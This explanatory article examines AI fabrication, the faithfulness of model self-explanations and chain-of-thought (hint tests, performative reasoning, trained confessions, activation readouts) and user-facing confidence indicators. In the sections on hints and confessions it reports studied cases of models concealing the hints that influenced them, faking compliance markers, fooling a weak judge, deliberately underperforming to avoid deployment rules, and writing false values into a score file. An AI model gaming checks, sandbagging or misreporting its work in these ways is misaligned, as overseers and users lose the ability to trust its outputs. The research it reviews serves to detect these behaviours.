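The attribution graph shows a different method. Some features estimate the sum at about 92. Others respond to the final digits, 6 and 9, and activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together these give 95. The researchers found the same features whether they gave Haiku the bare sum or asked in a chat, so the format of the question doesn't explain the mismatch.

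Haiku's explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9. The explanation also includes carrying a 1, but the graph shows a rough estimate instead. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned the two skills separately. In their view, training gave it a way to get sums right, and it learned to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations in its training text.

A user who wants to check the sum can follow the school method and confirm that 95 is right. Facts about obscure people can't be checked this way. If a chatbot's answer contains a made-up dissertation title and an explanation that the title was recalled from a library catalogue, the user can't check the title by calculation and now has to verify the explanation too.

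### Stated confidence and admitted guesses

When a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", it generates the figure the same way it generates any other text. The figure isn't calculated from the token probabilities behind the answer, so the two can disagree. Developers can train a model to state figures that match its accuracy, but a user can't tell from a single figure whether the training worked.

Asking a model the same question again can show that its stated confidence is too high. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. If it had claimed 90% confidence each time, it would still have been wrong at least twice.

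Obeso and colleagues' tests of two Llama models suggest that asking a model which details it guessed also works poorly for long answers. This may be because the model has no usable signal that a detail is false. In the Karpathy case, the "known answer" features were active even though the answer was wrong, so a confidence figure based on them would probably have been too high.

### Planting a hint

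Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Some chatbots show it to users, often only as a summary. Because the model writes this text before the answer, it can influence the answer, so one might expect it to be more faithful than an explanation that the user requests afterwards. Researchers check this with a hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
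2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

The test is similar to deleting a sentence from the prompt in ContextCite. If the model changes its answer because of the hint, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some of their hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others suggested wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and that the correct answer was A. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later paper on the same question, gives their figure for DeepSeek R1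 as 39%.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning models therefore seem more likely to disclose what influenced them, but the rate varies with the hint, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is.

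Both studies looked only at cases in which the hint affected the answer. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, counted every response. They tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. The weak hint was a user's remark that the answer might be A, and the strong hint was a developer's note that the correct answer was A. The hints were right for the 146 puzzles whose answer was A and wrong for the other 299.

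| Study | Model | Cases counted | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model used the hint | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | Model used the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek R1 | Cue influenced the answer | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek R1 | Strong wrong hint changed a right answer to A | 97% (30 of 31) |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek R1 | All strong wrong hints | 94.6% |
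| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek R1 | All strong right hints | 1.4% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek R1 | All weak wrong hints | 29.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek R1 | All weak right hints | 4% |

The lower rates from Chen and colleagues are probably a better guide to fabrication than the 97%, because the puzzles behind the 97% were very easy for R1, which solved all but one without a hint. R1 usually reached the right answer in its reasoning and then had to deal with a note that contradicted it. In one response, it worked out that the answer was B, discussed the note, and still gave A as its final answer. A user who read the reasoning would have noticed the switch. On a hard question, a hint can push an undecided model towards one option without contradicting anything it has written, and a model that lacks a fact is in a similar position.

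One objection to the 1.4% is that R1 didn't need a hint that agreed with its own solution, so it had nothing to report. Cornish and Rogers reply that R1 still had to decide to ignore the hint, and that a faithful account would include this decision. Their reply is not very convincing, since a useful explanation can leave out things that made no difference.

Their evidence about rechecking is stronger. Without hints, R1 wrote that it was double-checking, or looked for another arrangement, in about 62% of responses. With a strong, correct hint, that share fell to 45.2%. The hint apparently made R1 check its work less, even though R1 mentioned it only twice. The researchers caution that they could count only the checks R1 wrote down, and that they tested one model on one kind of puzzle.

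### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A chain of thought can also mislead by appearing to work towards an answer that the model could already have given. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this in DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They stopped the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

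- A probe read the activations for all the tokens up to that point.
- They made the model choose an option immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

If the probe predicts the answer long before the reader can, the text doesn't show how settled the answer is. The researchers call such reasoning performative. They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning continued. A difference near 0 means the text and the activations revealed the answer at about the same pace.

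For R1, the difference between the probe and the reader was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

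The probe results alone don't prove that the model had already chosen its answer. On an easy question, a probe might predict the final answer from the activations for the question, much as a well-informed person could guess it. Making the model answer early gave similar results, and this is better evidence because the answer comes from the model itself.

Fabricated names and dates usually come up in questions that require recall, and the written reasoning was least informative on those questions. Still, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they may be signs of real uncertainty. But the shifts did not consistently happen at the same point as the backtracking. A smooth chain of thought also doesn't show that the answer is right, because the probe predicts what the model will answer, not whether it is true.

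### Training a model to confess

Developers can train a model to report on its own answers instead of relying on the explanations it gives by default. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a confession, on request. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower that reward.

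In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model added "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences to make them look compliant, but wrote in its confession that the lengths were wrong.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up post by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why a model might not learn to cheat in the confession as well. Suppose that on a hard coding task, an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, and a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but admitting the trick and pointing to the evidence is easy. If the admission convinces the judge more than half the time, training favours it over the lie.

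OpenAI tested this idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the rules.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess only 4.4% of the time. As worded, this is a share of all responses. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of responses, 22% of the violations would have gone unconfessed. If it had broken one in half of them, about 9% would have.

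The average is even less informative about factual errors, because the 4.4% combines tests that provoke hallucinations with tests of scheming and other misbehaviour. OpenAI adds that almost all the missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't detected. Many fabrications are undetected mistakes. For example, a model that recognises Karpathy's name and wrongly attributes a famous paper to him may not detect the error, so it would not report it in a confession.

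The training may not fix this, because the judge can work without the right answer. That makes confessions easy to use on many tasks, but a judge that can't determine whether a birthday is false also can't reward the model for reporting that it is.

Barak and colleagues found that training mostly made the model more likely to state plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, where before it was more often unsure. Results got worse on one test of deliberately poor performance, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but often left out that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. They also note that a confession may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. When another model checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, it often did better reading the chain of thought than the confession.

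### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

An explanation is easier to judge when an experiment has already shown what influenced the answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used results from such experiments as training data. For one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

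The trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task, scored 58.1% when predicting Qwen's answers, and untrained Qwen scored 8.9%. About half the answers changed, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it would nearly always have answered no if a user had asked whether a hint mattered.

The researchers also asked the models to predict the results of activation patching on simple facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of. The trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for untrained Qwen.

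Li and colleagues take the gap between Qwen and Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The gap in the hint task has a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint just by answering the question, while Llama would often answer differently. The gap in activation patching is harder to explain this way, but it is also smaller.

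These results concern the effects of changing an input or an activation, and they don't show whether a model can identify a title it invented. The explanations also come from a separately trained copy of the model, so a company would have to run the copy alongside its chatbot or show that training the chatbot itself doesn't change its answers. The researchers warn that more faithful explanations could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy a model is, and that important explanations need checking with experiments on the model.

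### Turning activations into words

Some methods translate the activations directly instead of asking the model for an explanation. The simplest is the logit lens. The last step of a model turns the final layer's activations into a score for each token, and the logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer. The result is a list of the words that the layer seems to make most likely. It works well for late layers but often gives nonsense for early ones, because activations take a different form there.

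Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J, called a Jacobian, and calculate

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

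Here h is the list of activations, "norm" rescales it, W is the model's table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging over many texts identifies what the activations make the model likely to write in general, even if it doesn't write it in this case.

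In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the list. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the representation of each concept into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping the word part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

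So the part of a representation that controls what a model can report may be a small part of what the model uses. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives an example. The researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the word directions. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Something similar might explain the mismatch in Haiku's addition, though nobody has shown this.

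The summary reports that recalling simple facts mostly doesn't depend on these word directions, which is a problem for explaining fabricated facts. A guessed birthday, for example, may leave no word such as "guess" for the method to find. In one case, "manipulation" appeared as Claude Opus 4.6 typed false values into a score file to make a system look better, but that was deliberate falsification, which differs from filling a gap in knowledge with a plausible date. The basic version of the method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, so it misses most full names and titles.

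An activation oracle can give fuller answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them, such as whether the model was unsure of a date. However, the oracle is itself a language model and can fabricate its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, so an oracle that called a date doubtful might be giving its own assessment of the date rather than the original model's. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle that can't report certain concepts even when the activations contain them.

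*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a readout of this kind to fabricated answers. Its detector uses the logit lens at each layer but keeps only the entropy of the word probabilities, not the words themselves, so it can flag an answer but can't give the reason in words. Gurnee and colleagues' tests of verbal report show that a model can name a concept it holds or one that researchers have planted. A comparable test for fabrication would check whether the words differ between true and invented answers to the same kind of question.

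### Comparing the explanation with the behaviour

A user can borrow the logic of the hint test without any access to the model, by treating the explanation as a prediction about what the model will do:

1. **Ask again in several new chats.** The earlier answer should not be in the conversation, because the model may simply repeat it. If the answer keeps changing, the model is probably guessing, whatever confidence it stated.
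2. **Remove the reason it gave.** If the chatbot claims to have relied on a sentence in a document, delete the sentence and ask again. An unchanged answer counts against the explanation, unless the same fact appears elsewhere in the document.
3. **Remove a reason it didn't give.** If the original question contained a suggestion, such as "I think it was 1958", leave it out. If the answer then changes consistently, the suggestion mattered, even if the explanation didn't mention it.
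4. **Reverse the question.** Ask whether one building is older than another, then whether it is younger. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses contradictory questions to find unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. If the chatbot answers yes to both and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments is a rationalisation.

In the museum example, suppose the chatbot's explanation attributes "1958" to the sentence about the opening. Deleting that sentence would leave the answer unchanged, while deleting the one about the fire would probably change it. The user would learn that the explanation was wrong and where the date came from.

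If a model behaves as its explanation predicts, that supports the explanation but can't prove it, because other processes could produce the same answers. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would pass most such tests, because the method it actually used also gives the right sum. An answer can also be wrong even if the explanation is faithful, since a chatbot can accurately report that it used a document that is wrong.

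## Showing confidence, warnings and sources to users

Few people will repeat a question in several new chats before using the answer. A company can run checks like these itself and show the result as a factuality indicator, which is a label, percentage, highlight or source link that helps users judge an answer. The designer has to choose between several forms:

| Option | Advantage | Alternative | Advantage |
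|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "low confidence" | Quick to read, and doesn't suggest more precision than the check has | Percentage, such as "30%" | Shows finer differences between answers |
| One rating for the whole answer | Works even if the check can't locate the error | Highlighted phrases | Show users which details to check |
| Separate indicator | Easy to find, and looks the same on every answer | Hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but" | Can explain what is uncertain, and stays in the text when someone copies it |
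| Link to a source | Gives the full context | Quoted excerpt | Takes less effort to check |
| Always visible | Reaches users who wouldn't think to ask | Shown on request | Keeps the answer easy to read |

### How people interpret "85% confident"

A confidence percentage is only precise if users know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta at the time, showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medication's side effects. The mock-ups showed confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a label that expanded to give more detail, or wording in the answer.

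All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One, who thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

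The label "85% confident" on an answer containing 20 facts could mean several things. If it is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is a 15% chance of at least one error. If it is the share of facts that are accurate, the answer contains three errors. If it is the chance that each fact is right, and those chances are independent, the whole answer has only about a 4% chance of being correct (0.85²⁰). A message such as "17 of 20 facts matched a source" would be clearer.

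Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. Some objected that a number is vague unless the system explains how it was calculated. One person was happy with a label for easy questions but wanted a percentage for questions about health.

### How often people check answers

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Nearly 95% reported checking answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to search online, and many people looked at the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods.

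Users do have some interest in confidence ratings. When the researchers asked them how important it would be to know that a chatbot wasn't confident, 79% rated it important for health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. People may want this information without thinking to ask for it, which is a reason to show at least a short warning from the start.

Self-reports probably overstate how often people check answers, but they suggest that people decide case by case. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on the possible consequences of an error. One participant who didn't check explained, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable". *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of explanations for answers based on retrieved documents, found that some participants ignored the explanations when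 they felt they knew the topic. An indicator may therefore have little effect on people who mistakenly think they know the answer.

### An experiment with six kinds of indicator

Warren and colleagues then tested indicators on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person looked at a screenshot of one question and answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N, or the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

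The researchers assigned each person at random to one of six conditions:

- **No indicator.**
- **Confidence label:** "high" or "low" confidence in small text under the answer, with a "Learn more" link.
- **Confidence bubble:** the same information in a more prominent chat bubble.
- **Confidence percentage:** 85% or 30%.
- **Source label:** icons for sources under the answer.
- **Sources and confidence language:** the same icons, plus wording such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

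Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

The researchers measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared:

partial η² = S_factor / (S_factor + S_error)

Here S_factor is the variation in ratings associated with one factor, such as the type of indicator, and S_error is the unexplained variation. For initial trust, partial η² was 0.003 for the type of indicator, or about 0.3% of the variation once the other factors are set aside. Confidence labels and source labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, but no indicator differed significantly from having none. Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while partial η² for correctness was 0.485.

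Unsurprisingly, the effect disappeared once people were told whether the answers were right, since a confidence label only helps them judge that for themselves. In ordinary use nobody tells them, so the first ratings are more relevant to a designer.

Among people shown a confidence level, answers marked as high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The stated confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did. Its effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, so a high-confidence label made false answers more believable too.

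After people learned whether the answer was correct, their trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was and fell by 1.42 points if it wasn't. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable because people punish a confident error more than unnecessary doubt. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Trust rises when an answer turns out to be right, whatever the label, so comparing confident errors with correct answers labelled as uncertain mostly shows the effect of correctness. People who saw a high-confidence label also tended to give more favourable ratings at the start, which left more room for those ratings to drop.

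The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were correct. "High confidence" was as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one, so the experiment can't show what an accurate indicator would do. Each person also saw only one screenshot, so nobody could open a source, act on the answer or learn from experience whether the labels were reliable.

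### Highlighting numbers in a search tool

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with an indicator that did track errors. In it, 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, repeating the task for several pairs. One group saw plain text. The other two saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given its token a probability of 50% or less, and one of these groups also saw more probable measurements highlighted in green.

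The third and last pair was a trap, because the tool often gave a wrong measurement with low confidence. The share of people who chose the right car was:

| Display | Right choice on the trap question |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who asked for the full comparison in their first query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. People's ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed, so a questionnaire alone would not have measured most of the benefit.

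The improvement looks less impressive given that there were only two cars. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so highlighting mostly stopped the tool from misleading people. In the researchers' first experiment, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar question right. The two experiments used different participants, but the gap suggests that warning people about unreliable information helps them much less than giving them reliable information.

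Spatharioti and colleagues also made the highlights unusually accurate by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair. As a result, false alarms were rare and the red highlights were likely to appear where the errors were. The experiment shows that people can use accurate warnings, but a company would still have to build a detector that produces them.

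### When highlights miss the errors

Token probabilities were much less useful in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens the model had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had often changed.

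In one task, the code added an unwanted "0" to every result. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return", while the highlights based on edits marked only the "0". Across the three tasks, the results were:

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
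| Rated usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. A product normally couldn't have those corrections, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what a current detector would achieve.

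Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that a programmer can give a variable many names, so any one name has a low probability without being wrong. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, still treats low token probabilities as a sign of higher fabrication risk. They are some evidence of risk, but on long answers, token entropy, a related measure, did much worse than Obeso and colleagues' probes.

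The highlights in the experiments described here came from token probabilities, other people's edits or the researchers themselves. None of the experiments showed people a probe's score or a feature from inside the model, so they are only indirect evidence of how users would respond to shading based on a probe.

### Highlighting everything or only the doubtful parts

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) tested highlighting styles on 104 employees of a large technology company. All of them read the same short answer about Beyoncé's films, which the researchers had written so that about half of it was wrong, along with a correct passage from Wikipedia. They then saw the answer in six styles, made up of three designs that were each applied to whole phrases and to single words. One design coloured everything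 from red (false) to green (true), another coloured only the doubtful parts, and the third added numerical scores.

More participants preferred phrases (53%) than words (27%), and colouring every phrase was the most popular style for phrases. Participants also rated answers with every phrase coloured as easier to check than plain text (4.74 out of 7, compared with 4.29). Numerical scores made no significant difference to this rating. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study also strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting.

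All six styles increased trust in the system, from 2.63 for plain text to between 3.21 and 3.62, even though half the answer was still wrong. This increase may be reasonable, because a system that marks its errors correctly deserves more trust than one that doesn't, and a user can trust the system more while rejecting the parts it marks in red.

Trust fell among the 17 people who had first rated the answer as accurate and rose among the other 87. Do and colleagues think this suggests that people adjusted their trust in the right direction. Some of the change may be regression to the mean, since people who start with an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more average one later. The researchers assigned all the scores by hand, so participants never saw a false alarm or a missed error.

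A user who takes "85% confident" to mean that the system has checked an answer may well read green highlights the same way. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link parts of a model's reasoning to the facts in the question that support them. Among 63 students, the highlights helped people recognise correct answers but also led them to accept more incorrect ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson found in 2025 that warning users by highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but made them more likely to reject correct answers, according to Warren and colleagues' summary.

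In a much larger experiment, colour highlighting reduced trust however the researchers used it. For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans AI-generated search results on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Orange marked text in which the model supposedly had low confidence, and green marked high confidence. People trusted results with both colours less than unmarked results, and trusted results with only orange even less. They also clicked less and spent less time on the results.

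In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, highlights made people search more. This differs from Li and Aral's result, possibly because Spatharioti's participants had to choose the right car, while Li and Aral's only had to judge a text. A user who needs an answer has more reason to investigate a warning than one who is just browsing and can move on.

### Hedged wording

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself instead of through colours or labels. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a preregistered experiment with 404 people, publishing their plan before they collected the data. According to a summary of the paper, people who saw expressions of uncertainty relied less on wrong answers and answered medical questions more accurately. First-person wording, like the phrase in the title, worked particularly well.

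Warren and colleagues note in their review that small changes in phrasing can make a large difference. "I'm not sure, but" may lead one user to look for a second source and another to dismiss the whole answer. People also differ widely in what they take phrases such as "very confident" to mean, so using words instead of percentages doesn't entirely remove the ambiguity.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested changes to how GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 worded uncertainty when explaining their multiple-choice answers. In one experiment with 81 people, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy with the changed explanations than with the usual ones, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

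Hedging is promising if it depends on a reliable check and not just on the chatbot's own choice of words. A company could have software insert a fixed phrase whenever a detector or search finds a problem. The wording would then be consistent, and the company could test whether users understood it.

### Links and quoted excerpts

Source links made people trust AI search results more in Li and Aral's experiment. Trust rose as much among people randomly given broken or invented references as among those given correct ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. People who saw references also clicked more and spent more time on the results, but this extra activity doesn't guarantee that users will notice a bad source.

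Checking an answer can take a lot of work even when its sources are genuine. In Do and colleagues' study, numbered references increased trust from 2.63 to 3.40 but reduced the rating for ease of checking from 4.29 to 3.81. The answer in the study wrongly dated *Austin Powers in Goldmember* to 2003 and cited two sentences from Wikipedia. One sentence gave the correct year, 2002, and the other was about a film from 2003. Both references were relevant, but readers had to compare the sentences to discover that the answer had mixed up the films.

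A quoted excerpt saves the user from opening a page and searching it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts for this reason, and preferred to see them in a section that expanded under the answer rather than in a pop-up window. One said she probably wouldn't check a link if she was in a hurry. Others had followed chatbot links to pages that didn't exist.

An excerpt needs to include the disputed detail. A quotation about Beyoncé's role in the film would appear to support the answer without showing whether the year is correct. The display should put the answer's "2003" next to the source sentence containing "July 2002" so that the reader can easily see the contradiction.

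### Examples from public products

Warren and colleagues note that commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, commonly provide links and citations. This is easy to do when a chatbot has searched the web, but an ordinary link doesn't show whether the page supports the answer.

OpenAI's online playground, a page where developers could try its models, let them highlight tokens with high or low probabilities. The feature is reasonable for people who know what a token probability is, but an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who described it in 2023, suggests that such highlighting would be a poor way to point ordinary users to errors.

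Google took a more general approach with AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine. It explained how the summaries worked, listed pros and cons, and claimed that using "high quality web results" reduces hallucination. Li and Aral found that this text had no effect on trust on average, but increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. That increase is worrying because the text doesn't help new users tell which summaries are wrong.

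### A design for a doubtful citation

ChatGPT's answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation gave the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but an invented title and the wrong year. A system with a detector and access to library records could handle such an answer like this:

1. **Check the details separately.** The detector flags the title and year. The system then searches for the exact title, and separately for any dissertation by Kalai.
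2. **Correct the answer if the record is clear.** If the search finds the real dissertation, the system replaces the title and year and quotes the catalogue entry. There is no reason to leave a known error on the page with a warning beside it.
3. **Mark only what remains in doubt.** If the search finds nothing, the system highlights the title and year. It leaves the university unmarked.
4. **Describe the check in a short, visible message.** The message appears next to the highlighted words:

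> We found no record of this title in two library catalogues. Check it before you cite it.

5. **Offer the evidence on request.** An expandable section names the catalogues, shows the search terms and quotes the closest matches.

The message contains no percentage because a user could easily misread one. It also reports only what the search found. A catalogue may be incomplete, so "This title is fabricated" would be too strong. If the system hasn't confirmed the university, it shouldn't colour that detail green, and the expandable section should list it as unchecked.

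A link to Carnegie Mellon's website would probably make this answer worse, because a working link and a correct university could make the invented title more believable. A link to the real ImageNet paper would cause the same problem in Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy. In that case, the system should quote the line that names the paper's authors.

Running the search before showing a warning also removes some of the detector's false alarms, though this adds a short delay. The remaining false alarms will mostly concern obscure works that the catalogues don't list, and for these the user needs to see where the system searched.

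## Measuring whether users trust the right answers

A test of whether transparency builds trust has to measure trust in right and wrong answers separately. People usually defend transparency by arguing that it builds trust, but a message that two library catalogues have no record of a dissertation should make the reader trust its title less. Transparency can do both if trust falls for the invented title and rises, or at least holds, for answers that deserve it.

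### How transparency might lead to trust

A display that shows which details are doubtful or where a claim came from could help users judge individual answers, so that they accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. If the warnings prove reliable over time, users would also have good reason to trust the system. To support these claims, researchers need experiments in which people decide what to do with right and wrong answers, with and without the display.

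Transparency could also help developers, who may be able to remove a certain kind of fabrication if they can locate its cause. Users would then get a more reliable model without seeing a display. To show that this works, developers would have to reduce fabrications on new questions by more than they could have without looking inside the model. Goodfire's use of probes as a training reward is partial evidence that they can.

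Outside experts could also vouch for the system, much as engineers vouch for a bridge that most drivers couldn't inspect. This would require that the experts have access to the model, that their verdicts predict how often it fails in use, and that users hear about the verdicts and respond sensibly. Even Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only a minority of prompts, so experts with the same tools could vouch for only part of what a model does.

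User studies test only whether displays help people judge answers. If the displays don't help, developers may still be able to use the methods behind them to remove errors.

### Why average trust is the wrong measure

In many studies, people rate their trust in a system and researchers compare the average ratings. A higher average is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Li and Aral raised people's trust in AI search results by adding invented references, which made the results no more reliable.

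Trust ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. It splits the answer and the papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which relevant claims the answer included or left out. The interface lowered people's stated trust but did not significantly change how much they relied on the chatbot. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly describes an experiment that cautioned people about AI as a source of information. Their general trust fell, but AI-generated misinformation still influenced their reasoning.

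Users' choices can also improve with little change in their trust. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car-buying experiment, highlights doubled the share of right choices on the trap question, but ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed.

### Two acceptance rates

A better approach is to record which answers people accept and calculate two rates:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / right answers shown

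acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

Over-reliance is high when the second rate is high, and under-reliance is high when the first is low. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a company adds an indicator. These are invented results:

| | No indicator | With indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
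| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 12% |

The indicator halves over-reliance. It also helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, since the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grows from 10 to 35 percentage points. If the indicator had only made users more suspicious of every answer, both rates would have fallen by about the same amount.

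Even so, users make 4 fewer correct decisions. They reject 8 more wrong answers but also 12 more right ones, because there are four times as many right answers to reject. A user who accepted everything would make 80 correct decisions, more than users in either group. Counting correct decisions therefore favours blind acceptance whenever a model is usually right.

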